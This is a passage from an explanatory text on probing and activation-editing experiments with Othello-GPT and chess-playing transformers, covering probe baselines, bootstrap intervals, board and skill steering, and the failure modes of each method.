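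*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with random labels for words. A prompt-based probe got 74.48% of them right, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the activations may already contain what the probe needs. For Othello, assigning random labels to pairs of consecutive moves should work better, because a weighted sum can't fit thousands of unrelated answers.

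Another option is to shuffle the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, shuffling labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. In Othello, the student would shuffle D3's labels among all boards after move 20, and do the same for every other square and move. The probe could then learn only how common each label is for that square at that move, so its accuracy should drop to about 62%. This would reveal whether a probe uses only the move number.

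The linear black-and-white probe would pass this test, with 75% against 62%, even though it barely distinguishes the two colours. Its 13 points of selectivity come from identifying empty squares. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property in question. That interpretation is too generous when one part of the property is much easier to decode than the rest. The untrained-network baseline helps prevent another error, crediting training with information that random weights already preserve.

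### Confidence intervals over games

Garg's 200 test games provide about 100,000 readings of single squares, but these aren't independent, because consecutive boards share most of their squares and one misread disc can stay wrong for many moves. Garg therefore resamples whole games to compute the 95% intervals. For the linear black-and-white probe, the interval runs from 73.8% to 75.2%, compared with 74.2% to 74.8% if the readings are treated as independent. For the linear relative probe, it runs from 98.1% to 99.0%, about six times as wide as the interval that assumes independence.

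A student can compute a confidence interval for a probe's accuracy in a few lines of code. They draw 200 games at random from the 200 test games, allowing repeats, calculate the accuracy, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two probes, they should resample the difference between their scores on the same games. This prevents them from reading anything into a gap as small as the one between 98.6% and 98.5%. Resampling games doesn't show how much the result would change if someone retrained the network. Measuring that would require training several networks.

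Every check in this section compares a probe's predictions with a set of labels, and none involves the network's choice of moves. If the early layers computed the board perfectly and the later layers ignored it, the floors, the accuracy on discs, the control tasks and the intervals could all look just as good. Garg makes the same reservation about headroom, which does not test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes; only an intervention can test that.

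## Editing the internal board and checking the moves

A student can test whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that a probe reads by changing one square of that board inside the network and checking which moves the network predicts. They run the first part of a game through the network, stop after a chosen layer, and alter the activation at the latest move so that the probe reads, for example, a black disc on that square instead of a white one. The remaining layers run on the altered activation, with the input moves unchanged. An Othello program supplies the legal moves on the real board, $B$, and on the edited board, $B'$. If the predictions switch from the legal moves on $B$ to those on $B'$, the edited part of the activation influences the network's predictions. If they don't, the network may not use what the probe reads, or the edit may have been too weak or too late.

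### Scoring one flipped disc

After the moves E3, D3, C4, white can play B3, B5, F3 or F5. If the student edits D3 from white to black, white's only remaining disc is D5. B5 becomes illegal because it needed a white disc at D3 to enclose C4. D2 becomes legal because the discs between it and D5, at D3 and D4, are now both black. B3, F3 and F5 remain legal.

Li and colleagues take the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and compare this set $T$ with the set $L'$ of moves that are legal there:

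$$\text{errors} = |T \setminus L'| + |L' \setminus T|.$$

The first term counts false positives and the second counts false negatives. In the example, $N$ is 4. If the edit had no effect, the network would still rank B3, B5, F3 and F5 highest. B5 would then be a false positive and D2 a false negative, giving a score of 2. If D2 replaces B5 in the top four, the score is 0. The displayed log-probability of D2 should rise from around −11 to about −1.4, and that of B5 should drop by a similar amount.

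Both sets contain $N$ moves, so every false positive comes with a false negative and the error count is always even. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits had no errors. This error count is already the Hamming distance between the sets, which Tapken, in slides for Heidelberg University, proposes as an alternative to error rates.

The score needs an unedited baseline, because many edits change few moves. On average, an edit in Li and colleagues' benchmark changes the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares, and the unedited network makes 2.68 errors. The second number is higher because a single change can produce two errors. If an edit only adds a legal move, $N$ goes up by one, and the unedited network misses the new move and fills the extra place with an illegal one.

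The top-$N$ score ignores how probable each move is. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* points out that an edit can lower a legal move's probability considerably without pushing it out of the top $N$, because illegal moves start with almost no probability. The score can also overstate an edit's effect. If the other legal moves have log-probabilities near −2, a newly legal move that reaches −4 counts as a full success, although it is only about a seventh as probable as the others.

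Lee and colleagues count every move with a probability above 1% as predicted. Under this rule, B5 would be an error if it kept a probability of 2%, even if D2 had a higher probability. A student can print both scores, along with the probabilities of the moves that should appear and disappear.

### Gradient descent on the activation

When a student trains a probe, gradient descent changes the probe's weights and leaves the activations alone. Li and colleagues reverse this. They freeze the nonlinear probe $p$ and change the activation $x$ until the probe reports the target board:

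$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the same loss as in probe training, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. For a linear probe with one row of weights $w_k$ for each possible content of a square, the gradient for one square would be $\sum_k p_k w_k - w_{\text{target}}$, so every step would move $x$ towards the target's row and away from the average of all three rows weighted by $p_k$. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient changes direction as hidden units switch on or off, so the method takes many small steps.

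Editing a single layer is usually not enough. In an example that Li and colleagues plot, they flip C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe on the next layer reads the original disc again. The edit changes only the activation at the latest move, so attention heads in later layers can still bring in information about the real board from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeat the edit on the output of each subsequent layer, up to the last. After several of these edits, the later layers no longer reverse the flip.

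The paper's main text reports the best results from starting after the fourth layer, which makes five edits in all. Edits that start earlier alter layers where the internal board is not yet reliable. If they start too late, the probe reads the new board, but too few layers remain to work out new moves from it. However, an appendix gives layer 5 as the best starting point, with 0.22 errors using the plain method. A student who reproduces the experiment should try both starting layers.

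A single activation encodes all 64 squares, so the gradient for one square may alter others. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes elsewhere on the board, with ten weights from 0 to 0.9. The errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 without any clear pattern, so the penalty doesn't seem to help. The optimiser, step size and number of steps made little difference.

### Adding a probe direction

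Nanda distrusted edits by gradient descent, since so powerful a method can easily push a network far from its normal operation. With a linear probe, he could change one number instead. He took the unit vector $d$ that separates "mine" from "yours" on a square, measured how far the activation extends along it, and reversed that coordinate:

$$x' = x - (1+s)(x \cdot d)\,d.$$

The formula multiplies the current coordinate by $-s$, so a coordinate of 3 becomes −3 when the scale $s$ is 1 and −12 when $s$ is 4. If the coordinate starts at 0.2, a scale of 1 only moves it to −0.2, which may be too small to change anything. Nanda edited only once, after the fifth layer, and his first attempt worked. Another case worked only when he moved the edit one layer earlier, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. Newly legal moves also tended to get lower scores than the original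 ones. He regarded these case studies as the weakest part of his work.

Nanda and colleagues fixed this by adding a set amount in the direction of the desired content, at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_{\text{target}}.$$

To turn D3 black in the example, the student adds the "yours" direction, since white is to move. Adding "mine" by mistake would strengthen the representation of the white disc already there and hardly change the predictions, so the student might conclude that the network doesn't use the probe's direction. The student can also easily edit the wrong position in the sequence. After three input moves, the vector belongs at index 2, and adding it at the end of a padded 59-move array has no effect on the prediction for move 4.

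The table gives the average number of errors per case before and after editing.

| Edit | Method | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable position | Gradient (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable position | Gradient (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Gradient (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 |
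| Erase a disc | Direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit after move 30 | Direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | "Flipped" direction subtracted (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The two methods are about equally good at flipping a disc, with 0.12 and 0.10 misplaced moves per case. But a single vector addition is much easier to interpret than a long optimisation, because the student knows exactly what changed. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that direction (last row) works less well. It shifts the predictions towards a board without the flip, but many errors remain.

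The unreachable positions are the strongest evidence in the table. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned from a similar training game which moves follow. The edited D3 board above is also unreachable. The players can fill C4, D3 and E3 only in the order E3, D3, C4, which leaves D3 white. Erasing a disc is a more extreme edit, because the list of moves includes one on that square and a filled square never becomes empty again. The network still predicts moves that fit the edited board in nearly every case.

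### Choosing the layer and the scale

The layer where a probe is most accurate is usually not the best one to edit. Accuracy peaks after the sixth or seventh layer, but edits generally work best around the middle of the network, where the board is mostly complete and several layers remain to use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also found that linear edits affected the moves only at certain layers, about halfway through the network. The directions from Nanda's seventh-layer probe worked for edits after the fifth layer, so students may not need a new probe for each layer.

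Researchers disagree on how many layers to edit. Nanda and colleagues found that errors stayed high unless they edited enough layers. They suggest that either information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream or later layers undo the change. Baldwin flipped two discs by editing only the fourth layer and got almost ideal predictions after a little tuning. A strong push at one layer may have the same effect as weaker pushes at several, but Baldwin reports these disc edits only as examples.

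Scales from different studies aren't comparable. If the student has normalised the vector to length 1, a scale of 5 moves the activation 5 units along the direction. If they use a raw row of probe weights with length 0.3, the same scale moves it only 1.5 units. In Nanda's formula, the scale multiplies the existing coordinate. The right edit size also depends on the norm of the activations, so an edit that works at move 20 may have no effect at the first move, where the norm is much larger.

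The student can set aside a few hundred edits for tuning, try every layer with about ten scales, and plot the average error as a heatmap. The errors should fall as the scale rises, level off, and rise again once the edit is strong enough to disturb unrelated parts of the board. The student then picks a scale where the errors first level off and tests it, without further changes, on new games. As a control, they repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector also lowers the errors substantially, something is wrong with the setup.

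Tuning a method on the test cases makes it look better. Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once by adding one vector per square, and report almost no errors on 1,000 cases. But for each case they tried every combination of ten scales for each vector, which means 1,000 attempts when editing three squares. Their description suggests that the score uses the best attempt, in which case it shows only that some combination works. A student who has to fix the scales in advance will probably see more errors, as Nanda's experience with two discs suggests.

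### Latent saliency maps

Editing can also show which discs matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues choose a predicted move, record its probability $p_0$, and then edit one square at a time. If $p_s$ is the move's probability after they edit square $s$, the saliency of that square is

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s.$$

They colour each square by this value, with red where the edit makes the move much less likely, and call the result a latent saliency map. An ordinary saliency map would colour the input moves, but this one colours board squares, whose contents are not given in the input.

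For the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, the red squares are almost exactly those that make the move legal. The championship version's maps are more complicated, and many other squares matter. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on features of the whole board. That is plausible, but the championship version also represents the board less accurately, so some of the extra colour may be noise from imprecise edits.

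A student can work out the expected map in advance for a network that divides probability evenly among the legal moves. After E3, D3, C4, white has four legal moves, each with a probability of 0.25. The table shows what happens to B5 and F5 when the student flips one disc.

| Disc flipped | Legal moves afterwards | Saliency for B5 | Saliency for F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | F3, F4, F5 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
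| D3 | B3, D2, F3, F5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D4 | B3, B4, B5, F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| D5 | B5, D6, F3, F5 | 0 | 0 |

B5 is legal because white can enclose C4 between B5 and D3, and C4 and D3 get the highest values. D4 is not on this line, but flipping it gives white four more legal moves, which halves the probability of each move. A student could easily mistake D4's value of 0.13 for evidence that the network uses D4 to judge B5. Dividing B5's probability by the average probability of the legal moves on the edited board removes this effect.

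F5 shows a limitation of the method. White can enclose E5 between F5 and D5, or E4 between F5 and D3, so the move stays legal whichever single disc the student flips. No square on its map therefore stands out because the move's legality depends on it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem but do not solve it. They also note that when a move captures several discs in a row, only the first appears important, because the move remains legal if one of the others changes colour. Editing pairs of discs would reveal the two lines that make F5 legal, but it would require many more runs.

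### Replacing the whole board and changing the turn

Editing one square can also change its neighbours. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping the corner disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a legal move at B4 a low probability because the edit had also flipped B2, as the probe showed. Adding $\alpha d_{A1}$ to the activation changes the score along B2's direction by $\alpha\,(d_{A1}\cdot d_{B2})$, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. With $\alpha = 10$ and a cosine similarity of 0.2, B2's score changes by 2. Baldwin couldn't tell whether this overlap comes from the network or only from the probe. Students can detect the problem by reading all 64 squares from the edited activation before they look at any moves.

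Spillover makes it impractical to change ten or more discs one by one, so Baldwin replaced the entire activation. The method starts from the scores $z^*$ that a linear probe should give for the desired board and works backwards with the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix $W$:

$$x^* = W^{+} z^*.$$

This gives the shortest activation whose scores are as close as possible to $z^*$. Since $W$ has only 192 rows, $x^*$ has no component in at least 320 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, and anything the network had stored there for the latest move is lost. Baldwin got the typical scores for each kind of square by averaging over real positions, and calls this the least rigorous part of the method.

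When Baldwin inserted a board from another game after the fourth layer, the network clearly separated the moves that were legal on the new board from the others. Across roughly 28,000 replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the board was replaced after the fourth or fifth layer, although the probe read the board best after the sixth. When the board was replaced earlier, it mostly reverted to that of the real game, and when it was replaced later, the activation lacked other results that the network needed to choose its moves. This is stronger evidence than flipping a single disc that the probe's directions carry most of what the network needs halfway through, although attention can still bring in information from the original game's earlier moves.

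Baldwin also trained a probe that predicted whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. Adding the probe's "black to play" direction after the first layer switched the model's predictions from white's moves to black's. In one example, nearly all the new predictions were right, but two illegal moves had equally high probabilities.

The board probes help explain the errors. Changing the turn should swap "mine" and "yours" on every filled square. The labels did not change immediately after the edit, but over the next few layers the network built a new board that fitted the changed turn. This board contained mistakes, which seem to have caused the illegal moves. Even after an edit at the third layer, the network reached a reasonably coherent board. Turn edits worked badly in the first few moves of a game, and edits at later layers needed larger scales. It is therefore best to edit the turn before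 the network has used it to compute the board, and a disc's owner after the board has been computed.

### An accurate probe that didn't give control

In another experiment, Baldwin gave each simulated player an invented feature, a favourite corner. The player chose the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A new network trained on 5 million such games learned both the rules and the preferences, and early in a game its top predicted move was on the favoured side of the board. A probe could identify a player's favourite among the four corners with up to 99% accuracy.

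Using that probe to change the preference worked only partly. Baldwin could make a square near the new corner the network's top-ranked move, but the previous top move still ranked above the other legal moves. No setting fully reversed a preference from the top left to the bottom right. Baldwin also had to repeat the edit at several layers, and stronger edits gave all moves similar probabilities, whether legal or not.

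Unlike the turn edit, the preference edit disrupted the board representation immediately, and later layers gradually restored the real board. A player who favours the top left soon has many discs there, so a probe can predict the preference from the positions of the discs alone. To check this, Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on the ordinary network, which had never seen players with favourite corners, and it reached 93%. Most of the 99% therefore didn't require a separate representation of the preference. The direction the probe found probably mixes the preference with the positions of many discs, so pushing along it changes both.

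This may be the most useful of the failed edits for a class. The probe's score looks as good as those of the board probes, and it takes little extra work to compare it with the score from a network that would not be expected to represent the feature. Students who make this comparison before trying to steer the model can predict that the edit will disturb the board.

### Using one game's probe on another game's board

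Chawla and colleagues asked whether a network that has learned two games keeps a separate board for each. They trained each network on ordinary Othello and a variant. In the variant NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line. In DelFlank, the player removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards under different rules.

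The researchers trained a linear probe for each game on the shared network, then used the probe for ordinary Othello to edit boards in the variant. These edits were nearly as effective as edits with the variant's own probe. This is not surprising for NoMidFlip, because the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. The ordinary Othello probe also worked for DelFlank, even though the similarity was only about 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees.

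Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network shares one board representation across the games. The edits support this, but the test is fairly lenient. They pushed the activations at all eight layers with a scale of 5, which they did not fully optimise and say may be stronger than necessary. With a similarity of 0.67, a push of 5 units along one direction also moves the activation 3.35 units along the other, which may be enough for the edit to work. Repeating the comparison with smaller scales would show whether the borrowed probe fails first. The result also implies that a successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction a network uses, because directions some distance from it can also work.

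The researchers then edited which rules the network applied. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, so the network has to divide its predictions between the two games. Adding a vector that separates the games shifted the predictions towards NoMidFlip at the fifth layer but had little effect at other layers. The board representation barely changed. In a more targeted test, they steered three parts of the fourth and fifth layers. Among moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards it and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important attention head in the fifth layer left the share unchanged, so it is unlikely that steering just any part of the network would have had the same effect.

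With DelFlank, editing the second and third layers worked, and editing the fifth did nothing. Random DelFlank games soon contain moves that ordinary Othello forbids, so after about twelve moves the network almost never gets a game that is legal under both sets of rules. It appears to settle on one set early. A student who found the best layer with NoMidFlip and edited only that layer on DelFlank would wrongly conclude that the network can't be steered.

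### Probes that read well and steer badly

The preference probe failed because it picked up real correlations between features. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe another way for an accurate probe to fail, which comes from how the researcher fits it. They study regression probes, which predict a number instead of a category. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If one first rotates the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each coordinate is

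$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the coordinate's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $n$ is the number of examples.

Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second coordinate, which the network may not use. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points almost entirely along the first.

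Emneby and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, and on the language model Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth. The table compares the probes with a direction trained directly to produce the right change in output. Lower numbers are better in every column, but they can only be compared within the same network.

| Direction | Small transformer, reading error | Small transformer, steering error | Llama-2-7B, reading error | Llama-2-7B, steering error |
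|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained for steering | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probes were the most accurate at reading but the least effective at steering. In Llama-2-7B, editing with the least-squares direction worked no better than leaving the network alone. Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal this problem. On the small transformer, the least-squares probe read unseen sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet steering with it had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty $\lambda$ by how well the probe steers, because choosing it by accuracy alone would make it too small.

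They did not test Othello-GPT, and their theory doesn't cover logistic probes like the ones students train on the board. The low error counts for Othello edits suggest that these probes avoid the worst of the problem. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs with weight decay, which shrinks large weights, and ended training when the validation loss stopped improving. Early stopping has a similar effect to weight decay, because gradient descent is slow to build up weights on coordinates that hardly vary. A student who replaces the training loop with an exact least-squares solver, coding "mine" as 1, "yours" as −1 and "empty" as 0, loses both protections. Comparing the accuracy and edit errors of such a probe for several values of $\lambda$ would make a good short project.

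### Other explanations for a successful edit

An edit can work for the wrong reason if it pushes the activation to values that never occur in real games. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier research warning that such values can activate pathways the network never normally uses. To reduce this risk, they copied values from real inputs instead of choosing a scale. The same idea works in Othello. To make D3 "yours", the student finds another position after the same number of moves where D3 really is "yours", and replaces only the coordinate along D3's direction:

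$$x' = x + (d\cdot x_{\text{other}} - d\cdot x)\,d.$$

If this natural-sized edit also changes the predicted moves, the student can be more confident that the network uses the direction in ordinary play. If only edits several times larger work, they show that the direction can control the predicted moves, but it may not normally do so.

The choice of layer also matters for negative results. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences that lead a game-playing network to predict illegal moves. Targeting a board probe was not an effective way to find them. When the network predicted an illegal move, the board that the probe read agreed with the real game more often than the prediction did. Training the network and the probe together hardly improved the predictions. The paper concludes that the causal link between the board and the moves is weak.

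But that probe reads the activation that goes directly into the final prediction step, and edits this late also do little in Othello-GPT. The finding is therefore compatible with a network that uses the board halfway through and has already computed its move predictions by the end. Distinguishing this from a network that never uses its board would require editing the middle layers.

Even if a network scores perfectly on these tests, it may also be able to compute the same moves without using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that edits still work well after move 30, but that late in the game the network often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board.

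## What changes when the game is chess

A student can test whether a chess network tracks the board by entering the first half of a move and checking whether the network completes it legally, which doesn't require reading any activations. Toshniwal and colleagues did this with 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, using networks trained on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. When they entered the square of the piece that the player actually moved next, 74.0%, 92.9% and 97.7% of the completed moves were legal, respectively. For other pieces that could have moved, the figures were 65.5%, 85.8% and 91.9%. Those pieces often had no sensible legal move, so the training games contained few moves like the ones tested.

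The test therefore doesn't separate where a piece stands from where a good player would put it. To test only where pieces stand, Toshniwal and colleagues put a letter for the piece, such as N for a knight, before a random 15% of the moves in the largest training set. If a student then enters N after a list of moves, the network should output a square where a knight stands. The output was a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. This second test takes only a few lines of code, but it needs a network whose training games include the letters, and each prompt covers only one type of piece, while a probe can read all 64 squares at once.

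### A network that reads one character at a time

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether a network needs random games to form a board representation that a probe can read. Othello-GPT had given poorer results when trained on championship games than on synthetic ones, and Karvonen suspected that 132,921 human games were too few. Far more human games are available for chess, and Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million from the website Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both have 512 numbers in the residual stream, like Othello-GPT.

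The games are in PGN, the usual text format for chess (`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`). The network reads one character at a time and predicts the next from a vocabulary of 32 characters. "Nf3" gives the piece and its destination but not its starting square, so the network has to work out which knight can reach f3. Toshniwal and colleagues avoided this notation because a prompt of "B" could refer to either bishop.

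The 8-layer network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network's 99.8%. At 99.6%, a network that plays 40 moves has about a 15% chance of making at least one illegal move. The two networks scored 46% and 64% against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated roughly 1300 Elo, with a draw counted as half a win. Karvonen checked 100 of their games and found that by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data, so the networks weren't replaying games from memory.

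### Finding the character to read

In Othello every move is one token, so a student can read the board at every position in the sequence. A chess move takes up several characters, so the student has to choose which character to read the board from. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen describes reading the board at the full stop after the move number on white's turns, and at the space before black's move on black's turns. At both characters the last move is complete and the network is about to start the next one.

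Each game begins with a semicolon, and the network plays less well without it. The string `;1.e4 e5 2.Nf3` therefore has these reading points, counting from zero as Python does:

| Index | Text so far | To move | Board to use as the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `;1.` | White | Starting position |
| 5 | `;1.e4 ` | Black | After e4 |
| 10 | `;1.e4 e5 2.` | White | After e4 and e5 |

The blog post says to read black's activations at "every even" space, which is correct only if the first space is number 0. A student who counts from 1 will choose the space after black's move, when white is about to play. The "black" probe would then be a second probe for white, but it would probably still be very accurate because its data would all come from one side's turns. The student can catch this mistake by printing the text up to the chosen index for a few games.

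Moves differ in how many characters they take, so the same turn falls at a different index in each game. The code in *chess llm interpretability* searches each string for the right characters, then cuts all games to the number of turns in the shortest game. Its data notebook also drops games shorter than 365 characters, about half of all games, and cuts the rest to that length. At around 11 characters per turn, this leaves roughly the first 33 turns. A high score on this data is therefore weak evidence about endgames, and a student who wants to study them has to change the cut-off.

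### Thirteen classes, most of them rare

Each chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, which makes 13 classes. A linear probe for the whole board therefore has 512 × 13 × 64 = 425,984 weights, more than four times as many as in Othello. Karvonen trained one set of probes on white's turns and another on black's. Within one set, "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours", which works like the relative encoding in Othello. A single linear probe for white and black pieces on all turns reached only 86% accuracy.

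That is higher than the 75% in Othello, but it doesn't mean that this network represents black and white better. In a position with 24 pieces left, a probe that recognised every empty square and every type of piece but guessed the colours would score 81%. Any accuracy above that may come from squares where one colour is much more common. Early in the game, for instance, a pawn on the second rank is almost certainly white.

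Karvonen trained separate probes for the two sides on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe got 99.1% of squares right on the 8-layer network and 99.6% on the 16-layer one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. Students who follow the blog post will find slightly lower figures there, 98.0% and 98.6% for networks trained on the same kind of games and about 71% for untrained ones. At 99.1%, the probe averages 0.58 errors per board, so as many as 58% of boards could contain a mistake. Fully correct boards are therefore worth counting as well as correct squares.

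Overall accuracy can also be high when a probe fails on rare pieces. There are usually at most two queens on the board, so a probe that never predicts a queen can still score 96.9%. Karvonen therefore gives an F1 score for each class. On the 16-layer network all 13 scores lie between 0.983 and 0.998, and on the 8-layer network the lowest is 0.973, for the opponent's rooks. The untrained networks reach about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for the pieces. The trained networks score higher on "my" pieces than on the opponent's in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One possible reason is that the network needs the exact positions of its own pieces to move them.

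To see the result, the student plots the probe's log-probability for one class, such as the black king, on all 64 squares. Clipping the values to between −2 and 0 leaves a bright square on a dark board. Without clipping, the squares on white's side are darkest, which Karvonen interprets as the network being very confident that the black king isn't there. This may come partly from the probe, because its training data contains few or no examples of a black king on those squares and it can learn to rule them out in every game. Comparing the heatmap with an average over many games would show how much of the pattern is specific to this position.

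The repository includes a random-label check that draws a new label for every square of every board. The check can therefore reveal a bug that leaks test labels into training, but it can't measure selectivity.

Accuracy peaked at the sixth layer of the 8-layer network and the twelfth of the 16-layer one. Karvonen finds this surprising, since the deeper network could have finished computing the board just as early and used the remaining layers to choose a move. He guesses that the network computes the board, the possible moves and other features in parallel. Mei has since proposed an algorithm for how a similar network computes the board, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

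### Deleting a piece

The standard edit in Othello flips a disc, while Karvonen's edit in chess removes a piece. The student first finds the network's top move, say c2 to c3 with a white pawn, and deletes that pawn from a copy of the board in a chess program. The student then subtracts a multiple of the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Finally, the student samples five moves from the network and checks whether they are legal with the pawn gone. The code skips kings, because chess requires one on each side.

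An Othello edit can be limited to the latest move, but the chess network predicts a move one character at a time. The code therefore subtracts the vector at every character, including those the network has just written. If a student edits only the full stop before the move, the edit can reach later characters only through attention and may lose its effect halfway through the move.

Karvonen tested 5,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal.

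| Network | Edited? | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | No | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | No | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Much of the rise from about 41% to over 90% could occur even if the edit only made the network avoid moving the deleted piece, and the network still treated that piece's square as occupied. The deleted piece is the one the network was most likely to move, so most of the unedited network's illegal moves are moves by that piece.

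The column for the original board helps rule this out. For the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the moves after the edit are legal without the piece and 85.4% are legal with it. So at least 6.6% are legal only without it, for example because another piece moves onto or through the empty square. For the unedited network this share can't exceed 0.1%, because nearly all its moves are legal on the original board. These moves are the best evidence in the experiment that the network uses the edited square to work out what other pieces can do, so a student should count them separately.

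PGN complicates this. If white has knights on d2 and g1 and the student deletes the one on g1, the move "Nf3" is still legal because the other knight can play it. A chess program that checks only the move's text will count the move as a success.

The choice of layer matters about as much as in Othello. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, the fifth layer (numbered 4 in Karvonen's text because the code counts from zero) worked best, with 85.5% of moves legal. The sixth gave 77.2% and the fourth 73.4%. Edits at the first two layers gave 7.7% and 23.0%, which is worse than no edit, and an edit after the last layer left the rate almost unchanged at 42.5%. Karvonen got the 90.4% result by editing the last four layers with a smaller scale. Choosing the best scale for each position gave about 98%, but this is an upper limit, since a student wouldn't know the right scale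 in advance.

The edit also affects other pieces. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, it disappeared from the heatmap, but the remaining white pawns became fainter.

### The skill probe

Unlike random Othello games, human chess games are played by people of varying skill, and knowing how strong the players are helps predict their next move. Lichess records each player's Elo rating, so Karvonen could test whether the network estimates it.

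The first attempt, a linear probe that predicted white's rating between turns 25 and 35, was off by 150 points on average. A probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900 and even a poor guess was rarely far off. Karvonen then used a probe only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 88.6% of the time on the 8-layer network and 90.5% on the 16-layer one, against about 70% on untrained networks. The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, and the board probe at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board and the possible moves, and that its estimate of skill then affects which move it chooses.

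A probe this accurate could be detecting something that only correlates with skill, such as a popular opening. Karvonen therefore tried to change how well the network plays. The most effective vector was the average activation over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Karvonen added this vector to the network's activations at every character, or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games against Stockfish in each setting. Half of the settings started from the normal position and half from a board after 20 random moves. The table shows the network's score in percent.

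| Network and start | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because most ways of disturbing a network make it play worse. Karvonen kept the share of legal moves above 98%, so the network hadn't simply broken down, but a random vector of the same length would be a useful control. After a random opening, the vector raised the 16-layer network's score by a factor of 2.6, and improvements are much harder to produce by accident.

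Karvonen's explanation is that, after 20 strange moves, the unedited network classifies the players as beginners and predicts the moves beginners would make. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. So the network can play better than it does by default, and part of its apparent lack of ability comes from imitating weak players. Editing the network recovers less ability in games that begin from the normal starting position.

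Karvonen's edit worked better than Baldwin's attempt to change a player's favourite corner in Othello, although both probes were accurate. Karvonen's task was easier because the vector only had to shift play in a general direction, and even small changes are detectable in the score against Stockfish over thousands of games.

### Strategy, legality and the cost of the exercise

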